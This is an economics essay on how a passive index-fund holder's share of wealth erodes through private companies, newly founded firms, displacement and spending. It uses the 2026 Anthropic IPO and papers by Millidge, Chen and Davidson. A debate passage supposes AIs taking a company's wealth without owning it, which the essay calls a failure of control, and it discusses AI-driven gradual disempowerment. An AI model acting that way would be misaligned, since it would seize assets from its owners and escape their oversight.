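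Delay doesn't help everyone. A retiree who sells shares every month to pay her rent has to take whatever price the AIs offer that day.

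## Private firms that an index fund does not own

Even a fund that tracks the whole stock market leaves out private companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, was already worth more than a trillion dollars when it listed its shares in November 2026, and index funds had owned none of it directly.

The coverage gap, k, depends on how much company wealth is in private hands and on how well private companies do. Let w be private companies' fraction of all company wealth, Rv the return on private companies and Rl the return on listed ones. The average owner earns (1 − w) × Rl + w × Rv, while the index holder earns only Rl. The difference is what he misses:

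k = w × (Rv − Rl)

Suppose private companies make up a fifth of the total and return 12% in a year when listed companies return 10%. The average owner earns 10.4%, so k is 0.4 percentage points. If private companies return 8% instead, k is −0.4 points and the index holder gains share. One spectacular private company isn't enough to make k positive, because k depends on the average return of all private companies, including those that failed.

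### From founding to index membership

A company's first shareholders are its founders, who later give some shares to employees as part of their pay. The first outside money often comes from wealthy individuals. Venture capital funds come next, investing money for pension funds, universities and rich families. A successful company may sell new shares in several rounds, usually at rising prices, and the later investors can include governments' investment funds and large listed companies.

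American law keeps most people out of these rounds. A company selling shares privately usually has to sell them to "accredited investors". Under the SEC's long-standing test, these are mainly people who have more than $1 million besides their home or who earn more than $200,000 a year. The rule is meant to protect people from losses they can't afford on companies they can't assess. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a place in a popular round, because the company chooses its investors. People shut out of these rounds may still own a little of these companies through a pension fund that invests in venture funds.

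In an IPO, the company and its banks decide who gets shares at the offer price, and most go to large institutions. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% for ordinary investors. Anyone can buy once trading begins. Founders, employees and early investors usually have to wait before selling, most commonly 180 days.

Index funds buy a newly listed company when their index provider adds it to the index. Most indexes weight a company by its float, the shares available for public trading. If a company is worth $1 trillion and has a float of 8%, the index counts it as an $80 billion company. A fund that owns 1% of every company's float would own 0.08% of this one, and it would buy more as insiders sold. Listing therefore gives the fund, at first, only part of the 1% stake it would hold if all the company's shares traded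 publicly.

### How much company wealth is private

Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. They divided the value of closely held shares in non-financial companies by those companies' total assets, using data from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Closely held shares belong to a small group of owners and don't trade publicly.

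This is only a rough measure of w. Closely held shares have no market price, so statisticians have to estimate their value. The calculation also compares the value of shares with the value of assets. Share values rise when investors expect higher profits, so the ratio can rise in a boom even if private companies haven't grown relative to listed ones. A family-owned supermarket chain also counts the same way as an AI start-up, so the 19% doesn't show how much of the economy's fastest growth is private.

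Trammell and Patel attribute the trend mainly to intangible assets, such as software and research, and cite a 2018 paper by Craig Doidge and colleagues. An outsider can estimate what a factory is worth, but to value a new method of training AI models, she would need to know how it works, and publishing those details would help the company's competitors. A large investor can send experts to examine the method in private. Small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares, and the company does better by selling to the large investor.

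Trammell and Patel expect companies to rely more and more on intangibles, which gives companies one reason to stay private. Concentrated wealth could give them another. Companies list to reach a larger pool of money, and if a few people owned nearly all wealth, reaching everyone else would hardly be worth the cost of listing. But Trammell and Patel also suggest that AI could reverse the trend toward private ownership by making intangibles easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool.

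Neither prediction fully matches what happened in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). These were the two largest IPOs in history. Both companies had a great deal of secret technology, but they evidently found going public worth the trouble once they needed that much money. By then, however, both had already grown enormously under private owners.

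### What wealthy investors earn from start-ups

*Private Capital Markets and Inequality* (Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal, 2026) measures what rich Americans gained by investing in young private companies. It identifies these investments using PitchBook, a commercial database of private deals. Rich individuals supplied 2% of the money that early-stage American companies raised in 2004 and 6% in 2022.

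By the end of 2022 the investments were worth $327 billion, almost twice what the same money would have been worth in the S&P 500, the Russell 2000 or the Nasdaq-100 stock index, which covers the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. To estimate the effect on inequality, Gocmen and colleagues replaced the investors' actual gains with what they would have earned in the Nasdaq-100. In this counterfactual, the share of wealth held by the richest 0.5% of Americans grew 26% less between 2010 and 2022.

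That 26% is a fraction of the growth in the top group's share, not of the share itself. The extra gain over an index was roughly $160 billion, and all American households together were worth about $140 trillion, so everyone else's share of wealth would have fallen by only about 0.1% over 18 years. The database doesn't capture every gain, and Gocmen and colleagues also present a version scaled to match tax records. Even so, returns like these could make a few thousand families much richer while hardly affecting an index holder's share.

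The study also found that private money helps keep companies private. When a change in the law increased a tax break for investing in small companies, more rich people invested for reasons unrelated to the companies' quality. As a result, start-ups became 5.6% more likely to stay private. Existing investors also earned more and invested more, which could allow private markets to keep growing.

These investors supplied at most 6% of early-stage money, and they may have been better than others at choosing companies or getting access to good ones. The coverage gap also depends on how the rest of that money performed.

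### What private investments earn on average

Researchers usually compare a private equity fund with a public index by calculating what the fund's investors would have earned if they had put the same money into the index on the same dates. Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar did this for American funds in *Private Equity Performance* (2005) and found that, after fees, the average fund earned about as much as the S&P 500. Returns varied greatly between funds, and managers who had done well tended to do well again.

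Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Kaplan found better results in 2014, using data on nearly 1,400 funds. Buyout funds, which buy whole companies with a lot of borrowed money, beat the S&P 500 by about 3 percentage points a year. Venture funds beat it in the 1990s and trailed it in the 2000s. But Ludovic Phalippou reported in *An Inconvenient Fact* (2020) that private equity funds had returned about as much as public indexes since at least 2006. How private funds compare with public stocks depends on the period, the kind of fund and the index. Borrowing makes buyout funds riskier, so part of any extra return compensates investors for that risk.

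An outsider who can buy only an average private fund therefore has little reason to envy those with wider access. But returns after fees understate how far the index holder falls behind, because managers can save the fees they collect. If a fund's companies return 15% a year and its managers take 4 percentage points, its customers only match an index that returns 11%, but the managers still increase their wealth relative to the index holder's.

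Funds own only some private companies. In *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment* (2002), Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jørgensen used American household surveys from 1989 to 1998 to study private businesses as a whole. They found that these businesses returned no more than listed shares, although their owners typically had most of their money in one company. Katya Kartashova extended the data to 2010 and found that private businesses did better than listed ones once the 1990s stock boom no longer dominated the sample.

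With private companies at 19% of the total, these results imply a small coverage gap:

| Private return minus listed return | Coverage gap (k) per year | Years for an index holder to lose half his share |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −0.19% | His share rises |
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| +3 points | 0.57% | 122 |
| +10 points | 1.9% | 36 |

The third row applies the best result for buyout funds to all private companies, so its estimate is probably high for the past few decades. The last row describes an economy in which the fastest growth happens in private companies, as it might if AI companies outgrew everyone else before they listed. An index fund would also miss more growth from a fixed delay before listing in a faster economy, because companies would grow more during the delay.

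### Why richer people earn higher returns

Rich people may earn higher returns for reasons besides access to private companies. Using Norwegian administrative data, Andreas Fagereng and his co-authors found in 2020 that richer households earned higher returns on their wealth, even within the same class of assets. The difference therefore wasn't only due to the rich owning more shares and fewer savings accounts. Laurent Bach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sweden but attributed most of it to richer households taking more risk.

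Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, offer an explanation for why the rich earn higher returns that doesn't depend on special access. Suppose someone can raise her return by 5 percentage points by researching investments full time. With $1 billion, she gains $50 million a year. With $10,000, she gains $500 and would do better to get a job. So the rich spend more time managing their money and earn more on each dollar.

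In Best and Dogra's model, a small minority eventually owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. The constant-share theorem doesn't rule this out, because people in the model who don't manage their own capital earn less than the market return and respond by spending their capital. They have no fund that would let them own a proportional share of everyone's capital and earn the average return. Real index funds offer this for listed shares, so an index investor is in the position of the model's passive owner only for assets the fund can't buy.

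Best and Dogra also suggest that cheap financial products, such as index funds and automated advisers, could increase inequality in the long run. In their model, when managing money brings a smaller advantage, a person has to be richer before doing it full time is worthwhile, so fewer people do it and each of them ends up owning more. They leave open how much of the rise in US inequality this explains, and note that other rich countries adopted the same products without the same rise.

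### Which AI developers index funds can own

Most of the leading American AI developers now belong to listed companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Meta develops its own models. SpaceX, which includes xAI, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026).

Anthropic filed for its IPO in the same month, when it was valued at $965 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). It sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97 on 19 November, the first day of trading. That closing price valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*).

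OpenAI is the main exception. It was worth $852 billion in March 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026), and planned to list soon afterwards. It has since postponed its IPO to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had hoped for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected.

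Index funds can't buy a company just because it has listed. The firms that publish indexes used to make most newcomers wait, and in 2026 some of them changed their rules for very large ones. In April, S&P Dow Jones Indices proposed exceptions for any company at least as valuable as the hundredth largest in its total market index, a threshold of $112 billion at the end of 2025. In June, S&P Dow Jones Indices rejected the exceptions for the S&P 500 but relaxed the rules for its total market indexes. Nasdaq (2026) had already announced in March that it would change the Nasdaq-100. The rules are now:

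| Index | Earliest entry for a very large newcomer | Minimum float |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 12 months after listing, unchanged | 10% of shares, unchanged |
| S&P Total Market Index | Five business days after S&P announces it, following the first day of trading | 10% of shares, or a float worth at least a tenth of the hundredth largest company |
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days, if among the 40 largest; otherwise three months | None; it was 10% |

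To join the S&P 500, a company must also have been profitable in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. S&P considered waiving this test for the largest companies but decided that size alone didn't justify an exception. Anthropic therefore can't join before November 2027, and may have to wait longer.

Until recently, delays like this rarely mattered for the largest companies. S&P found that six companies above its threshold were in its total market index but not in the S&P 500 at the end of 2004, and that there were none at the end of 2025.

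The gain a fund misses by waiting to buy a company depends on the company's float. S&P estimates that a company with a $100 billion float would have made up 0.18% of the S&P 500 in March 2026. If its price doubled relative to the market while the fund waited, the fund would miss a gain of about 0.18%. A company with a $1.5 trillion float would make up 2.6% of the index, and the fund would miss about 2.6%.

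The Nasdaq-100 usually weights a company by all its listed shares, including those outside the float. This could force funds to buy a large part of a small float, so Nasdaq now caps the value used to weight a company at three times the value of its float. In Nasdaq's example, a $1 trillion company sells 6% of its shares, worth $60 billion. The index then counts only $180 billion of the company's value, which gives it a weight of about 1%. If funds tracking the index hold $600 billion, they have to buy $6 billion of the company's shares, a tenth of the float.

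Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026), a critical newsletter post, compares index funds to geese force-fed for foie gras, because the funds have to buy the shares regardless of price. It cites an estimate by JPMorgan that the funds will need more than $12 billion of Anthropic's shares.

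Early entry reduces the coverage gap but can increase trading losses. Anthropic's share price fell below the $83 offer price in late November and had reached $121.04 by 3 December. A fund that bought on 25 November would have paid less than the IPO investors, while one that bought on 3 December would have paid 46% more than they did. No entry rule can guarantee a good price, but over many listings a fund that buys early will come closer to owning what investors as a whole own.

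### What index holders missed in Anthropic

Amazon lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 through notes it could convert into shares. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), the conversion price was about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At the offer price of $83 a share, each dollar invested at $2.09 was worth almost $40, and each dollar invested at $5.05 was worth about $16.

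An index fund investor couldn't invest in Anthropic while it was private, but he owned part of Amazon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) puts Amazon and Google's combined stake in Anthropic after the IPO at about 28.4%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, values the stakes at more than $300 billion at the offer price, including roughly $260 billion of profit. Amazon had already recorded some of this profit, with $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone (Fortune, 2026).

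Suppose that an index fund owned 1% of every listed American company just before the IPO. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.08 trillion:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| 1% of all of Anthropic | $10.8 billion |
| The fund's part through Amazon and Google | $3.1 billion |
| What the fund lacked | $7.7 billion |

S&P's estimates of index weights imply that the float of all listed American companies was worth about $63 trillion in March 2026, so the fund would have been worth about $630 billion. It lacked the equivalent of 1.2% of that value. Nearly all of Anthropic's growth came in the three years after Amazon's first investment, so the fund missed about 0.4% a year.

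This overstates the loss. Part of Anthropic's value was money investors paid in, including the IPO proceeds, and the index holder had kept his money and invested it elsewhere. Other listed companies also owned shares in Anthropic. Amazon also kept some of its notes. If it converted them all, its stake would rise to 23.8%, and index holders would own more than a third of Anthropic's growth through the two companies.

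Anthropic is also an extreme case that is easy to pick in hindsight. If every other private company had matched the stock market, Anthropic alone would have produced a coverage gap of at most 0.4% a year. Many other private companies did worse than the market or failed, which reduced the gap.

OpenAI could produce a similar loss, though index holders again own part of it indirectly through Microsoft, which held about 27% of the company after it restructured in October 2025. This protection depends on who happens to finance the next successful company. If Anthropic had raised all its money from private funds and foreign governments, index holders would have missed all of its gains before the IPO.

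### Would the gap favour AIs or rich humans?

If private companies grow much faster than listed ones, index holders lose share to someone else. Participants in an online debate disagreed about whether AIs or other humans would gain it.

One participant argued that people wouldn't have to rely on index funds, because AIs could invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money today. The participant thought this would fail only if the AIs were badly misaligned. A critic replied that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. The critic concluded that the idea that humans could live off index funds was already failing, because the law kept nearly everyone out of many of the largest gains.

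The critic's examples are partly out of date, since anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic or in xAI's parent company. But by the time the public could first buy Anthropic's shares, they had risen by a factor of 16 to 40 since Amazon's investments.

Another participant accepted that the law excludes most people but asked why this would help AIs, since humans should find it easier than AIs to qualify as accredited investors and could also have AI advice. The critic agreed that the law would probably exclude most AIs too, but said that a few might have access, perhaps because they worked inside the most successful companies, and that these AIs could copy themselves quickly to exploit it. The reply was that humans with the same access and their own AI advisers could expand just as fast.

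This led to the conclusion that restricted access would concentrate wealth among the humans who have AIs to help them and are allowed to invest in the best companies. AIs and other humans would lose share.

That conclusion seems right as long as the law decides who receives a company's profits. An AI that works inside a successful company doesn't own the company's shares, just as an accountant doesn't own the company whose books she keeps. The critic's worry becomes serious if AIs can take a company's wealth without owning it, but that would be a failure of control, not a result of investors lacking access to private firms. If ownership is secure, the coverage gap moves wealth from some humans to others, so humans as a whole could keep nearly all their wealth while the typical index holder's share shrank.

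Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could narrow the gap by making it easier for small investors to pool their money, and by changing regulations or taxes so that more companies go public. Just letting everyone buy shares in start-ups might achieve less. Gocmen and colleagues found that the same wealthy investors tended to earn the best returns year after year, so a newcomer could easily end up with the companies those investors had turned down. A fund that owned every private company in proportion to its value would avoid this problem, but it would need each company's permission to buy.

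## New wealth that never belonged to existing shareholders

A fund that owned every company in the world, including private ones, would own no part of a company not yet founded. The first shares in a new company go to its founders, staff and early backers, and any value those shares gain beyond the money paid in is wealth that existing shareholders never held.

Suppose all existing firms are worth $1,000 million and an index holder owns 1% of each, or $10 million. A founder then starts a company that is soon worth $50 million. If it sells something new and harms nobody, total wealth rises to $1,050 million and the holder's $10 million is 0.952% of it. If it takes all its business from existing firms, their value falls to $950 million and the holder has $9.5 million of the $1,000 million total, or 0.95%. His share falls by almost the same amount in both cases, but he becomes poorer only in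 the second, which economists call displacement. In the share equation, the founder's $50 million is new wealth going to others, n, in either case.

An index fund can buy into a new company later, but only at the market price. In 2014 Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion, mostly in new Facebook shares, for WhatsApp, a messaging company with 55 employees. Index funds that held Facebook gained a stake in WhatsApp, but the new shares diluted their stake in Facebook. WhatsApp had raised only about $60 million from outside investors, so nearly all of the $19 billion was new wealth for its founders, staff and venture backers.

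### Displacement in economic models

*Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) presents a model in which innovation hurts existing owners and older workers together. New firms compete away some of the profits of old ones, and new methods make old skills less valuable. Part of the gain goes to younger people, and older investors cannot buy a stake in that part beforehand. The economists compared how much households of different generations consume to judge the size of the effect, and found support for the model.

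Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015), in *Drifting apart*, offer a simpler version that applies directly to index holders. Each year new firms arrive and take a fraction of the economy's output, which depends on a displacement rate u. For small values, u is about equal to that fraction, and:

dividend growth of existing firms = growth of all dividends − u

Suppose total dividends grow from $100 million to $103 million, and new firms pay 2% of the new total. Existing firms then pay $100.94 million, so an investor who owns 1% of every existing firm receives 0.98% of all dividends. To keep holding the whole market, he sells a few of his existing shares and buys 0.98% of the new firms, which leaves him with 0.98% of every firm. People in this model consume all their dividends, so u has the same role as n.

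Everyone in the model receives a new firm each year, but most are nearly worthless and a few are extremely valuable. People would like to insure themselves by selling part of their future firms in advance, but they can't. Similarly, a real seventeen-year-old can't sell 10% of every company she will ever found, because the buyer couldn't make her found any and the sale would give her less reason to.

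Investors who dislike this risk demand a higher return for owning shares. Gârleanu and colleagues estimate that the risk accounts for about 2 percentage points a year of the extra return on American shares over safe assets from 1966 to 2012, roughly a third of the total. All shareholders earn this compensation, so it doesn't restore an index holder's share of company wealth.

Existing companies also produce new ideas, and their shareholders receive some of the benefit. In the model in *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018), inventors sell their ideas to firms and keep a fixed fraction of each project's value after costs. If a project adds $100 million and inventors keep 60%, shareholders gain $40 million. "Inventors" here means everyone who shares the gain except owners of listed securities, including founders, skilled employees, venture capitalists and executives. Their bargaining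 power comes partly from being able to leave. Kogan and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of founders of fast-growing American companies had copied or adapted an idea from an earlier job.

How much existing owners lose also depends on the technology. A better way of organizing work raises the output of existing factories, whereas a better machine helps only the firms that buy it, and their cheaper products reduce other firms' profits. Plants that opened in 1992 were about 50% more productive in their first year than plants that opened in 1967 had been in theirs.

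Kogan and colleagues estimated the value of new inventions from how share prices moved when companies received patents. When that value rose, the stock market as a whole tended to do worse, and inequality of income and wealth tended to increase. Their measure leaves out private companies and unpatented inventions, where an index holder would expect to lose most.

Part of the finance industry, including venture funds, exists to reduce this problem. Gârleanu and Panageas (2022), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, treat it as a costly way to share the risk of disruption between existing investors and newcomers.

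### The two percent dilution

William Bernstein and Robert Arnott found in *Earnings Growth: The Two Percent Dilution* (2003) that over the twentieth century share prices and dividends had grown about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy, because new companies produce part of economic growth and old companies keep issuing shares. Many investors in the 1990s had expected profits per share to grow at least as fast as the economy. Gârleanu and colleagues found that since 1960 the S&P 500's dividends per share have also grown about 2 points a year more slowly than all American dividends.

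A loss of 2% a year would halve a holder's share in 35 years. But that rate applies to a holder who spends all his dividends, and only part of it is n.

Suppose shares pay a 4% dividend, and companies issue new shares worth 2% of the market each year. Existing owners buy three quarters of these with their dividends, and founders and staff receive the rest as new wealth, so n is 0.5%. The average owner reinvests 1.5% of his wealth and spends 2.5%. An index holder who spends the whole 4% loses 2% of his share a year, but 1.5 points of that is because he spends more than other owners. If he reinvested as much as they did, he would lose only 0.5%. Pedersen's imaginary investor, who bought the market in 1926 and never reinvested a dividend, lost about 2.6% of his share a year for the same two reasons.

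The gap also includes established companies when they are first added to an index. Some of the banks that S&P added to the S&P 500 in 1976 were more than a century old.

Share buybacks complicate the estimate further because they pay shareholders, as dividends do, but aren't counted as dividends. Bernstein and Arnott found that new issues almost always exceeded buybacks in the twentieth century, but American companies have since bought back far more. Philip Straehl and Roger Ibbotson counted buybacks as payouts in a 2017 study of American shares from 1871 to 2014. Total payouts grew in line with the economy, and payouts per share grew in line with the economy per person. The two rates differ by population growth, which averaged about 1.4% a year over the period. Counting buybacks therefore narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In Sammon and Shim's data for 2002–2021, companies bought back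 more stock than they issued, which suggests that the gap has been smaller recently.

If dilution was 1.4–2% a year and existing owners paid for some of the new shares, n was probably around 1%, though this is a rough estimate. At that rate a passive holder loses half his share in 69 years. This dilution is at least ten times the loss from fees and better-informed traders, and the scorecards that compare index funds with active managers don't include any of it.

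### AI stocks as a hedge

Investors who fear that AI will displace them could buy extra shares in AI companies. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) works out how this would affect the prices of those shares. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and had AI systems write all of the paper except a preface and an appendix. He produced a first draft in April 2025.

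In Chen's model there is a small chance each year of a sudden jump in AI productivity. Total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes a quarter less. AI companies' part of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, which means their dividends more than triple. An extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household in these bad times as it was before, so people will pay a high price for AI shares even if the jump is unlikely:

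| Yearly chance of a jump | Price of AI stocks, in years of dividends | Price of other stocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

These figures assume that the jump never causes human extinction. If a fifth of jumps did, the last ratio would fall to 1.7, because investors would get no benefit from dividends in those cases.

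The hedge is only partial because households can't buy founders' private shares or shares in companies that don't exist yet. It is also expensive, since at a 1% chance a saver pays twice as much for each dollar of AI dividends as for other dividends.

Chen's model doesn't provide an estimate of n, because it assumes that the household's share halves. It also shows little loss for index holders. Listed companies' dividends together equal all consumption in the model, before and after the jump, so someone with 1% of every listed company still receives 1% of the total. This leaves nothing for the private shares to pay, which is hard to reconcile with the story of rich private owners. Chen attributes the household's loss mainly to wages, so the model is more relevant to workers than to people who live on an index fund.

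The paper also considers taxing AI owners. If output grew tenfold and the household's share fell to a twentieth of its old level, its consumption would halve without the tax. With a 30% tax, and 27% of the revenue wasted, the household would consume 3.5 times as much as it did before the growth. Its share of consumption would still fall from 70% to about 25%.

Another result is that households that can't buy private AI shares might rationally block AI development that would probably benefit them. Chen warns in the preface that this proposition is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction is impossible.

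### New kinds of capital and value that leaks away

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that humans would lose their economic power even if they began with all the capital, the law continued to protect it and nobody used violence. The most valuable assets in an AI economy may hardly exist today. He suggests AI minds and computing power as examples, and expects others that nobody can predict. Current owners have their wealth in existing assets, and moving it into new ones is costly when no one understands them.

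Millidge argues that humans cannot simply own a little of everything, because nobody can truly index an economy that is changing quickly. Growth is concentrated in a few new industries and goes mostly to new firms, and no one can buy a share of every start-up. New firms in a boom also may not want outside investment. Early industrialists often borrowed enough for one factory and built the next ones from its profits, so outsiders never received a stake.

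Millidge's most original point is that owners can't charge enough for their capital to capture all the value it produces. Suppose a landlord rents a field to a farmer. Everyone knows that the crop sells for £50 and that the farmer's family needs £30 to live, so the rent is close to £20. Then a manufacturer wants the field for a mill that will earn £500. The landlord doesn't know how much a mill can earn, so he asks for only £40. The manufacturer keeps the rest and can use it to buy his own land. Millidge expects AIs to be in the manufacturer's position. To keep them from gaining wealth this way, humans would have to charge every AI the most it was willing to pay, which would require understanding its business as well as it does.

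Millidge adds that even small losses compound. If existing owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they lose half of it in 69 rounds. If they lose 50% per round, they lose half in one. He guesses that incumbents keep less than half of the value in practice, but he doesn't measure this or give a round a fixed length. His conclusion depends almost entirely on these two numbers.

It also matters what the percentage refers to. Losing 1% of all wealth is much worse than losing 1% of new wealth. If newcomers receive a fraction L of all growth in wealth, and everyone reinvests at the same rate, an existing owner's share falls in proportion to W^(−L), where W is total wealth. The share then halves when total wealth has grown by a factor of 2^(1/L):

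| Newcomers' part of new wealth | Growth that halves the owner's share | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10³⁰-fold | 2,300 | 260 |
| 10% | 1,024-fold | 230 | 26 |
| 33% | 8-fold | 70 | 8 |
| 50% | 4-fold | 47 | 5 |

Past dilution implies an L of roughly 33%, since n was about 1% a year while the economy grew about 3% a year. The table supports Millidge's point that faster growth shrinks a passive holder's share if newcomers keep taking the same fraction of that growth, although faster growth alone does not. An owner who would have lost half his share over a lifetime could then lose that half in eight years.

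However, some of the value in the leak that Millidge describes is not wealth. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured only about 2% of the social value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. A shopper who would have paid $5 for a loaf and pays $2 is better off, but she doesn't own $3 of new assets. Value that leaks from owners reduces their share of wealth only if the recipients can save it.

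### Landed aristocrats in the Industrial Revolution

Millidge's main example is the European aristocracy. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players.

Thomas Piketty estimates in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that farmland made up nearly two thirds of the national capital of Britain and France in the early eighteenth century, and less than 2% three centuries later. If a family had kept the same fraction of all farmland throughout, its share of national wealth would have shrunk by about 1.2% a year.

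The timing fits less well. In *Men of Property* (1981), a study of British fortunes, William Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of the country's very richest people until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Landowners sold food, coal and building land to the industrial towns. Their decline came later, when railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe. British wheat prices fell by more than half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. A new estate tax also contributed. It began in 1894 with a top rate of 8%, and by 1919 the top rate had reached 40%.

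Unlike index investors, these landowners held most of their wealth in farmland, often in one or two counties. Many held it under strict settlements, which let the current heir collect the rents but not sell the land, until Parliament relaxed the rules in 1882. Others were lucky, such as the Grosvenor family, which owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia and is still among the richest in Britain.

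A duke in 1800 would have found it difficult to diversify. He could buy government bonds and canal shares, but families and small partnerships owned most of the mills and paid for new ones out of profits. British law restricted companies with tradable shares until 1825, and shareholders had no general right to limited liability until 1855. The first index fund for ordinary savers came more than a century later. The history of the aristocrats is therefore weak evidence about diversified owners, though it supports Millidge's claim that outsiders may be unable to buy into a new industry while it is growing fastest.

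Readers of Millidge's essay also objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced rare English surnames from 1858 to 2012 and found that families who were rich at the start were still richer than average at the end. But a family can stay rich for generations while its share of national wealth shrinks, and Millidge expects this to happen to many humans in an AI economy.

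### Who owns what AIs earn

A 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, disputes the economic part in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that human wages would disappear. But if AIs earn no wages either, he says, all income comes from capital and goes to the humans who own it. A few of them may receive most of it, but humans as a group would lose nothing.

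He also doesn't see why competition would force humans to give AIs property. An owner who lets her AI run the business unsupervised may well beat one who checks every decision, but she can still keep the profits.

If AIs did earn wages, Davidson expects competition to keep them low. Suppose an AI engineer earns $10 an hour and the computer it runs on costs $4. People can profit by renting another computer and running another copy, and they will keep doing so until the wage falls to about the cost of the computer. The AIs then spend everything they earn on computing, so the money goes to whoever owns the chips and the AIs never accumulate wealth.

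One critic objected that by the same argument, monkeys should have gained when most humans lived at subsistence, and they didn't. Davidson replied that human chip owners would receive what the AIs spent, whereas humans didn't spend their income on monkeys' goods. The critic also pointed out that competition is supposed to push companies' profits to zero, but some companies earn more than their costs, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall to the limit, but thought they might come close.

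How quickly human owners lose their share depends heavily on how much of their wages AIs spend on computing. Suppose AIs receive 60% of all income as wages and total wealth is five times yearly income. If they spend 95% of their wages on computing and save the rest, they save 3% of all income, so n is 0.6% a year and human owners lose half their share in about 115 years. If they spend only half of their wages on computing, n is 6% a year and the same loss takes about 12 years.

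Davidson's last defence is that governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Critics doubted this would be easy, because an AI that buys more computers could be consuming or investing, and a group of AIs could arrange its affairs so that a tax office couldn't tell which. A critic who co-wrote the 2025 paper added that people would then depend dangerously on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. Another critic replied that someone who loses her savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

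Most of this disagreement depends on whether AIs can own what they earn. If they can't, their wages belong to somebody else, and the size of those wages affects only which humans get rich. So far, the law mostly supports Davidson's view. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognizing AI systems as legal persons. But the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued for more than a decade that software could get much the same result by controlling an American limited liability company that has no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow it. Cryptocurrency raises a more practical difficulty, because whoever has the password to a wallet can spend what is in it. In 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal became famous for holding tokens worth more than a million dollars, although its developer, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet.

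If AIs remain property, automation could even reduce displacement. Investors can't buy a human inventor's future ideas because she can resign and take them with her, but an AI inventor's ideas belong to its owner. If that owner is a listed company, anyone who buys its shares gets a claim on those future ideas. The post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* describes an extreme case in which AI-run companies never become too large to manage well and the fastest-growing one enters or buys every other industry. It predicts great inequality between people who backed the winner early and everyone else. But an index holder who owned a little of each contender at the start would own a little of the winner, and few new firms would arise to displace it.

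Human founders, however, can own what they create. How much they keep depends on how much outside money they need. Anthropic needed so much money for computing power that Amazon and Google came to own more than a quarter of the company. If important new companies continue to need that much money, existing owners will supply it and receive shares in return. But AI could let one person with a modest computing budget do the work of WhatsApp's 55 employees. She would have no staff to share the equity with and little need for investors, so she could keep almost all the new wealth.

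## Spending, saving and taxes

An index holder can buy into a founder's new company only with money he hasn't spent. Spending is also the only term in the share equation he controls, and for many owners it is the largest.

Suppose Ruth and Sam each own $1 million of the same index fund. Ruth spends 3% of her wealth every year and Sam spends nothing. Both earn the same return, so it drops out of the ratio between their fortunes:

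Ruth's wealth ÷ Sam's wealth = e^(−0.03 × years)

This ratio halves in about 23 years, whether the fund returns 4% or 40%. In general, the halving time in years is 0.69 divided by the difference in annual spending rates.

Many owners spend their investment income and leave the capital alone, rather than spending a fixed fraction of their wealth. If the fund returns 3% a year, this is the same as spending 3% of their wealth each year. But if AI raised returns to 30% and Ruth still spent all of her income and none of her capital, her wealth would halve relative to Sam's in about 2.3 years.

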